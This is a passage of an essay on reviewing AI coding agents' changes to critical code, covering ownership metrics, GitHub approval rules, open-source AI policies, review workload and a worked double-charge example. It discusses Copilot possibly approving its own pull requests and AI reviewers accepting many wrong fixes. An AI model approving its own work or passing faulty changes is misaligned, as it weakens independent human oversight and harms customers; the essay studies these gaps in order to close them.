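Never Work in Theory's *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016) reports on a later study of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. The study found that modules were more likely to have defects after release if a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. This is a correlation too, but it suggests choosing approvers for their knowledge of the code they review. Amazon reportedly planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, though it denied this. Such sign-off would add little if the engineer had never worked on the system.

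### Ownership when an agent writes the code

Commit counts don't reliably show who knows the code once agents make many of the commits. Suppose the refund file has 100 commits. The head of the payments team made 40, and an agent made the other 60, three for each of 20 engineers from around the company. Counting the agent as one developer gives the file two major contributors and no minor ones, which looks like strong ownership. If the agent's commits are instead credited to the engineers who assigned the tasks, the file has one major contributor and 20 minor ones, the pattern associated with failures in Windows.

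The second count is more useful for deciding who should approve a change, because an agent usually doesn't remember its previous task. If the head of payments directs the agent, someone who knows the refund rules can notice that the second instalment has no record of its refund. If an engineer from the floor-map team directs it, perhaps nobody involved knows the rules. Such edits may become more common, because an agent does much of the work that used to discourage people from changing unfamiliar code.

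Bird and colleagues' data predate coding agents, so we can only guess whether the result applies to agents. An agent that reads the whole payment folder before every edit may make fewer mistakes than a visiting engineer. But the head of payments may slowly lose track of code that an agent writes, even though the commit history still shows them as its main author.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' and people's merged changes in popular open-source projects during the first half of 2025. Within 30 days of merging, 3.7% of the agents' changes needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The earlier comparison of Python projects by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues was more favorable to agents, whose changes introduced bugs about as often as human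 ones. Neither result covers critical code in particular, and differences in the tasks people gave to agents could explain part of the gap.

When an agent's change was fixed, the same agent wrote the fix 69.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that agents largely finish their own work. But the figure is based only on which account made the fix, so it doesn't show whether anyone directing the agent understood what had gone wrong, and the team needs an owner who does.

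### Who may approve an agent's change

GitHub treats the account that opens a pull request as its author, and authors can't approve their own pull requests. If an agent opens a pull request through an engineer's account, the engineer is the author, so someone else has to approve it.

If an engineer assigns a task to GitHub's Copilot agent, the pull request comes from Copilot. The engineer can approve it, but that approval doesn't count toward the number the repository requires, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says the rule is meant to ensure an independent review before the change merges. The rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals.

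GitHub documents this rule only for Copilot. When another company's agent opens a pull request through its own account, GitHub may have no record of who assigned the task, and that person's approval may count. The shop could require every agent to name the person who assigned the task, and add an automated check that fails if the only approval comes from that person.

GitHub also treats Copilot's agent like an outside contributor. When the agent submits a change, a person must approve any automated workflows before they run, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this requirement off to get test results sooner, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Teams whose workflows hold a key to the live shop should keep it on.

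### Approval by an AI reviewer

GitHub administrators can let an AI review count as a required approval. GitHub introduced the feature as a public preview in September (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). It is off by default, and administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If anyone adds commits after Copilot approves, the approval lapses.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. The announcement about approvals makes no exception for these pull requests. In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot could therefore approve its own change, even though a review by a similar model is hardly independent.

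The announcement also doesn't mention whether Copilot's approval can replace a code owner's. The shop can avoid the question by leaving Locked and Guarded files off the list of paths Copilot may approve and requiring a named team of people to approve changes to them. Copilot can still comment on those changes. For a report exporter or a dashboard greeting, an AI approval may be enough, depending on how the shop scores the risk of each change.

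### Labels and responsibility in open-source projects

A company can usually find out which employee directed an agent. Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so some have written rules about who is responsible for it.

The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted code but requires a person to take responsibility for it. Every contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. The kernel's guide *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code. It also asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version. The change then goes to the maintainers of that part of the kernel, who are listed in the MAINTAINERS file.

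QEMU, which runs virtual machines for many cloud services, adopted a stricter policy in 2025 of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. QEMU contributors make the same certification as kernel contributors, and the project considered the copyright and license status of AI output too unclear for anyone to make that certification honestly. The policy still allowed people to use AI for research and debugging. NetBSD, an operating system, had adopted a policy in 2024 that fell between the kernel's and QEMU's. It presumed AI-generated code to be legally tainted and required written approval from its core team before anyone added it.

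QEMU based its ban on the legal origin of the code, so the ban isn't evidence that agents write more dangerous code. Licensing matters less to a team that never publishes its software, but the team can still copy the requirement that a named person answers for every change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that found the terms of service for coding agents consistently make the user legally responsible for the code. They also cite evidence that developers feel less ownership of code as agents work more independently, so users may be responsible for code they don't think of as theirs.

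Labels like the kernel's help a team trace problems. If the shop finds that one model version often mishandled currency rounding, it can search for every change that version helped write. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) adds that clear attribution would let researchers compare the long-term quality of AI-written and human-written code.

### What concentrated ownership costs

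Requiring owners' approval moves review work to a few people. Lulla and colleagues compared the year before projects adopted a CODEOWNERS file with the year after. In the 139 projects whose files named individuals, pull requests rose by 27%, but the named owners' review activity rose by 61% and their approvals and merges by 73%. Total review per pull request hardly changed, so the file mostly moved work from other developers to the owners.

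This did not generally slow projects down. The trend in merge times did not change significantly in about 65% of them, and among the rest it improved more often than it worsened. But the data end in October 2024, before agents wrote a large share of pull requests, and many of the projects may not have required an owner's approval.

A simple queueing model shows how agents could turn a busy owner into a bottleneck. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a day and one owner can review *μ* a day, the average time from submission to a finished review is

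*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

Suppose the shop's only payments owner can review 10 changes a day. If 6 arrive each day, a change takes two hours, a quarter of a working day, to get through review. If agents raise that number by half, to 9, a change takes a full working day, four times as long.

People who tire of waiting for an owner's approval may work around it, creating more hidden dependencies. They might copy the refund code into a folder nobody owns, or store a refund reason in the delivery notes field because adding a new field would need approval. An agent told to avoid protected files may do the same.

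Owners under pressure may also approve changes without studying them, and GitHub's record of an approval doesn't show how long the owner spent reviewing the change.

Knowledge of the code can become just as concentrated. The median project in Lulla and colleagues' study named only one individual as an owner. If the shop's only payments owner leaves, nobody may remember why the code waits a fifth of a second before checking with the bank. Lists of owners also go out of date. Of ten sampled owners who weren't among their project's main contributors, three had made no commits, opened no pull requests and reviewed nothing between 2022 and 2024.

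### Sharing the load

Adding a second owner is the most direct remedy. In the same queueing model, two owners sharing 9 changes a day would finish each change in about an hour on average, instead of a full day. The second owner would also be qualified to approve changes that the first directs an agent to make. With only one owner, the shop would have to bypass its own rule or accept approval from someone who doesn't know the code.

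The shop should name a team rather than individuals, as the software consultancy SSW recommends, because lists of individuals go stale and duplicate a membership list the company already keeps. The team has to be small because any member's approval is enough. If 30 people belong to the payments team and 5 understand refunds, the other 25 can still approve a refund change. Every few months, the shop could remove members who have stopped working on or reviewing the code.

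New owners need practice before their approval counts. GitHub's required-reviewer rule can be set to need zero approvals from a team. GitHub then adds that team to the pull request but doesn't wait for its approval. The shop could use this setting for a team of trainee owners, who would see every change to the refund code, comment on it and compare their comments with the owner's.

The shop can also reduce the number of changes that need an owner's approval. The required-reviewer rule allows exceptions, so documentation changes in the payment folder don't have to wait for the payments team. Limiting how many agent changes to the payment code can be open at once would keep the owners from suddenly having too many to review.

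Bird and colleagues advised minor contributors to discuss a change with an experienced developer before making it. This would save owners time on the changes that remain. An engineer from another team could describe the planned refund change to a payments owner before starting the agent. If the plan would break the rule against refunding more than the customer paid, the owner can point that out in a minute, before there is any code to review.

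## Making and reviewing an agent's change to critical code

Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks an agent to log every attempt to charge a customer's card. The function that does the charging is short:

```python
def charge(order):
    key = new_key()
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return bank.charge(order, key)
        except Timeout:
            pass
    raise PaymentFailed
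```

If the bank doesn't answer in time, the program can't determine whether the payment went through, so it tries again, up to three attempts in all. The function creates the key once, and the bank treats requests with the same key as one payment, so a retry can't charge the customer again.

Each entry in the new log needs its own identifier, so the agent moves `key = new_key()` inside the loop to give every attempt a different key, and writes that key to the log. The bank now treats each retry as a new payment. If the bank took the money on the first attempt but responded late, the customer pays twice.

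The tests pass because their simulated bank always answers at once, so the loop never runs a second time. Suppose 1 in 200 real payments succeeds but still times out. With 100,000 payments a day, the shop would charge 500 customers twice. For two or three of them, the second attempt would also time out, and they would pay a third time.

The shop could put changes like this one through nine steps:

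| Step | What it catches | Would it stop the double charges? |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the invariants | Edits by someone who doesn't know a rule | Probably, if the agent reads the rule |
| Record present behavior in tests | Accidental changes in what the code does | Yes, if the simulated bank can take the money and then time out |
| Plant faults to check the tests | Tests that miss important faults | Yes, if the team then fixes the gap it finds |
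| Agree on a plan | Misread tasks and unsafe designs | Yes, if the plan mentions the key |
| Separate restructuring from new behavior | Faults hidden among moved lines | Not alone, but the moved line is easier to see |
| Keep the change small | Faults that a tired reviewer skips | Not alone, for the same reason |
| Have an owner read it | Broken rules that no test covers | Probably, if the owner follows the key through a time-out |
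| Release it to 1% of traffic | Faults that appear only in real use | Yes, after about 5 double charges, if someone is counting them |
| Prepare a rollback | Nothing, but it limits the damage | No, but it ends them quickly |

### Invariants and tests

The payments team starts with the rule that a customer pays at most once for an order, however many times the program attempts the charge. The rule belongs in the agent's task and in a comment beside the key. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who argues that teams rarely write such rules down in one place. Programmers used to learn many of these rules by asking colleagues before changing unfamiliar code, but someone with an agent can skip those conversations.

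Next, the team writes characterization tests, which record what the code does now. The team changes the simulated bank so that it can take the money and then send no response. In this test, the old function charges the customer once and the agent's version charges twice. Characterization tests also record any faults in the old code, so an owner should read the recorded results before anyone treats them as correct.

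When a change adds new behavior, GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends requiring a test that fails on the old code. For the shop, that could be a test that expects one log entry for each attempt.

It helps if different people handle the test and the fix. When Willison and Alex Garcia repaired security flaws in Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing data, one of them usually wrote the tests that exposed a flaw and the other wrote the fix. That way, two people looked at each flaw, along with agents running different models.

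An agent's change can pass the existing tests and still be wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that of 14,446 agent-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, 18.6% failed a stricter set of tests. Some of the stricter tests require more than a correct fix needs to do, however. When the researchers rechecked 60 of the fixes that failed, they judged 8 to be correct.

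The team can find such gaps in its tests through mutation testing, which means planting faults in a copy of the code, one at a time, and running the tests on each. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that fault. Standard tools mostly reverse comparisons, alter numbers and delete statements, so the team should also plant a violation of each written invariant. For example, planting a fault that gives every attempt a new key would show, before the agent had edited anything, that the original tests couldn't detect double charges.

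Running a three-minute test suite on each of 200 planted faults takes ten hours of computing, so it makes sense to plant them only in the function that the agent will edit. Some planted edits don't change what the code does, so no test can catch them.

### The plan and the size of the change

Before editing, the agent should list its intended changes and explain how the code will still obey each invariant. A plan such as "Add logging to the payment function" is too vague to help. If the plan says the agent will create a key for each attempt, a payments owner can suggest logging the attempt number instead. If a large agent change has no plan, GitHub's guide advises reviewers to ask for one before commenting, because the agent often gives up on such changes or misunderstands the task.

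Someone also has to check that the agent kept to the plan. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool Meta has for this. The tool uses the developer's conversation with the agent to infer what the developer wanted, turns the edited code back into a plain description, and compares the two. In a test on 118 changes, it was good at recognizing changes that matched the request or departed from it almost completely, but it correctly classified only about 35% of those with moderate or significant departures. The moved key would probably be hard for it to catch, since the agent did add the log as asked.

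Agents often restructure code while making another change. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 53% of agents' refactoring was in commits with another purpose. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues warn that a small bug fix could arrive with dozens of unrelated refactorings. If the agent had also split the payment function into three and renamed its variables, the moved key would look like part of the restructuring. When restructuring is a separate change, every characterization test should pass without edits, so an edited test is a reason to stop.

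Large changes also get less attention than they need. At Salesforce, AI tools increased the amount of code by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest ones then leveled off or fell. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with them. GitHub suggests asking for a smaller change if a pull request touches more than five unrelated files or if the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence.

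A team can also slow the agent down. In *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, Richardson proposes a different pace for each module, with the slowest for core business logic and for code that is tightly coupled or hard to test. A team could require that one of its members understand a change before it merges. This takes little effort for the payment function because it fits on one screen.

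### How well people review agents' code

The owner who reviews the change needs to read the whole function, and should not be the engineer who assigned it. In GitHub's ten-minute routine, the reviewer first checks for edits that weaken the automated tests, then for new functions that duplicate existing ones, and spends the next three minutes following the most critical path from input to output. In the payment function, the reviewer would check what happens to the key after a time-out. Critical code may well need more than ten minutes.

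Many agent changes get no review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects had no review. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no review, and the paper's figures imply that a person reviewed about 30% of each. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% on people's.

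Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied a problem that tests don't reveal, which is writing a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. They used a model to turn each function *f* into a list of numbers, **v**(*f*), so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. The redundancy score of a pull request is the closest match between any function it adds and any function the project already had:

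score = max cos(**v**(*new*), **v**(*existing*))

The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. Duplicates are particularly dangerous in payment code. If the shop had two copies of the charging function and fixed the key in only one, the other would keep charging customers twice.

Reviewers' comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful than their comments on people's changes, and less often angry or disgusted. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. However, the redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests in a single project, and the study did not test whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates. GitHub's guide cites the study as evidence that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, but a reviewer can politely ask for major corrections.

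*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that complex code makes review worse. In an experiment with 385 participants, people accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. Whether they were told that a person or an AI had written the revision had no clear effect. Complex code is therefore risky even when a very good agent edits it, because reviewers are more likely to miss the agent's mistakes.

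Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 65% of whom said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If part of a change remained uncertain, 44% said they would block an AI-written one, compared with 19% for a human one. For AI-written changes, they were also more likely to rely on their own reasoning about critical cases and less likely to accept test coverage as enough. This is the right approach for the payment function, where the tests pass and only reasoning about a time-out reveals the fault. But these answers are self-reported, and the experiment suggests that an AI label may change reviewers' behavior less than people think.

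AI reviewers also accept many faulty changes. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a web framework. All the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong. Across three effort settings for each model, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong fixes and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong fixes at low effort and 45% at high effort. For 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not have required the behavior that the fix got wrong, so these rates are uncertain. Most rejections of wrong fixes identified the defect, which made rejections more useful than approvals.

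Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, is more positive. In Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), he says that the company uses several Claude reviewers with different perspectives and that they catch "pretty much every bug". A varied group may well catch more bugs than a single reviewer, but Anthropic can't count the bugs that the whole group missed and nobody has found since.

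### Tools that point reviewers to risky code

Showing reviewers the history of the changed code and its author can help them find defects. *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024) tested Gherald, a tool that shows the author's experience and how often the changed files and functions have had bugs. In an experiment with 48 participants, those who used the tool judged risk more accurately and found more defects, but were not significantly faster. The author's experience is less informative when the author is an agent, but a history of bugs is still a useful warning.

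Spotlight, part of the same Meta system that checks the agent's instructions, picks out the places in a change that most need a person's attention. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes with known problems. In 9.8% of them, at least one of Spotlight's top five findings was in the right place, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. A person who read only the highlighted code would still miss most of the problems.

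Meta also used these signals to let some authors approve their own changes without another person reviewing them first. It has attributed no defects to those changes, but developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. This is a poor sign for changes selected as suitable for less review, although developers also revert changes for reasons other than defects.

Reviewers should also know what their AI tool tends to miss. In Meta's data, security accounted for 19% of useful human review comments but only 2% of the existing AI reviewer's comments, while almost a third of the AI's comments were about best practices. The human owner of the payment function should therefore focus on whether the shop can charge a customer twice, and leave naming and layout to the AI.

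### A higher bar for Claude's code

Cherny argues that Claude's production code should meet a higher standard than code written by people. In a statement that Willison quoted in September 2026, he lists Anthropic's safeguards, which include automated style checks, many tests, daily fuzzing (running the software on many generated inputs), and automated code and security reviews. He warns that a team without these safeguards can end up with code that is hard to maintain.

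The amount of code that agents write is one reason to agree. James Shore, whom Willison also quotes, points out that a team that doubles its output has to halve the cost of maintaining each piece of code to keep its total maintenance cost the same. Agents that duplicate existing functions raise the cost of maintaining each piece.

However, a double charge does the same harm whether an agent or an engineer moved the key, so the shop should hold everyone's changes to payment code to the higher standard. This would add little work, since most of Cherny's safeguards are automated and can check human code too. His argument matters more for ordinary code, where a person's change might get only a quick look and agents submit far more changes.

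Automated safeguards also depend on a realistic test environment. A fuzzer could send the payment function a million unusual orders and never find the double charge if the simulated bank always responded.

### Release and rollback

If the shop releases the new function to 1% of traffic, the function will handle 1,000 payments on the first day and charge about 5 customers twice. The error rate will look normal because every payment succeeds. To notice the fault, the shop has to compare the charges the bank reports with its own list of paid orders.

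The release also has to stay at 1% long enough for a fault to appear. If payments arrive evenly through the day, the chance of at least one double charge is about 19% in the first hour and more than 99% (1 − *e*⁻⁵) in the first day. A fault a hundred times rarer would probably cause no double charges in a full day at 1%, but would cause about 5 a day after the full release.

The quickest rollback is a switch that sends all payments back to the old function. The team should test the switch before the release and check that the old function can handle any data the new one has saved. The shop also needs a script that finds orders with two charges and refunds the extra charge. The script has to search by order number, because the two charges have different keys.

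### When formal proof is worth its cost

A formal proof shows that code obeys a written rule in every possible case, under stated assumptions. The payment function doesn't need one because a test can try every case. Leaving aside declined cards, each attempt can end in three ways:

- The bank takes the money and answers.
- The bank takes the money, but the attempt times out.
- The attempt times out and the bank takes nothing.

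The function stops at the first answer or after three attempts, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible sequences of outcomes. The customer never pays more than once if all attempts use the same key, but pays more than once in 8 of the 15 sequences if each attempt uses a new key. The test would also expose a fault in the original function. In 7 sequences, all three attempts time out, and the function reports a failed payment even though the bank has taken the money.

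Proof is worthwhile when there are too many cases to test, a failure would be severe or hard to notice, and the rule is short and rarely changes. The lock on gift-card balances is a better candidate than the payment function. If each purchase has three steps, the steps of two simultaneous purchases can run in 20 different sequences, and those of ten can run in about 4 × 10²⁴. Encryption code is also a good candidate, because a fault there can stay hidden for years.

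An agent can write the proof, and a separate program can check every step. People still have to check that the rule is right, and someone has to update the proof whenever the code changes. The proof also depends on its assumptions being true. If it assumes that the bank keeps every key, but the bank deletes keys after a day, a retry on the second day will charge the customer again.

### Simplify first, or leave stable code alone

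Some developers want agents to simplify complex code before doing any other work on it. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) argues that agents do better on clean code, so refactoring helps in every later session. The CodeHealth experiment supports this for medium-sized models but found no significant difference for the strongest ones. The better reason to simplify critical code may now be that human reviewers accept more wrong revisions when the code is complex.

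The argument for leaving stable code alone is that simplifying it is itself risky. Ferdous and colleagues searched the files changed in each commit for edits that could break other code, such as renaming a function. They found such edits in 6.7% of the files that agents changed while refactoring, compared with 2.9% of those that agents changed to add features. For people, the rate was lower for refactoring (4.4%) than for adding features (7.7%). The researchers did not check whether other code used the renamed parts, so some of these edits may have broken nothing.

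In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026), an agent refactored 24,620 contest programs twice, once using its own judgment and once with reports from a tool made by CodeScene, Borg's employer. A refactoring counted as successful if the tests still passed and the CodeHealth score rose. The reports increased the success rate by 21 to 26 percentage points overall, but reduced it for files scoring below 4.9 in C++ or 7.1 in Python, where deeper restructuring broke more programs. The agent used a small open model and could not see the tests, so a stronger agent with good tests might succeed on much of that unhealthy code.

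Stronger agents don't always achieve much either. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes five runs in which Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote characterization tests where needed and kept an edit only if the tests passed and CodeHealth improved. Three runs raised the score by only 0.1 to 0.5 points before running out of budget. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), Codex and Claude Code made most of their improvements in the first pass. Later passes added code and made its parts more dependent on one another without a matching gain in quality, so a team that does simplify should usually stop after one pass.

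Much of the dispute comes down to how often the code will change. Suppose simplifying a file has a chance *r* of introducing a serious fault, and reduces the chance of one in each later edit from *b* to *a*. If the faults are equally costly, simplifying pays off after

*n* = *r* / (*b* − *a*)

edits. If *r* is 5%, *b* is 2% and *a* is 1%, that is five edits. The shop's tax calculator, with 30 changes a year, would reach that number in two months. A file that changes once every five years would take 25 years, so the shop should leave it alone unless someone is about to rework it. Good characterization tests lower *r* and make simplifying worthwhile sooner.

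The payment function is already simple, so refactoring it would bring little benefit and could accidentally move the key. A one-line comment explaining why the function creates the key only once would protect it better.
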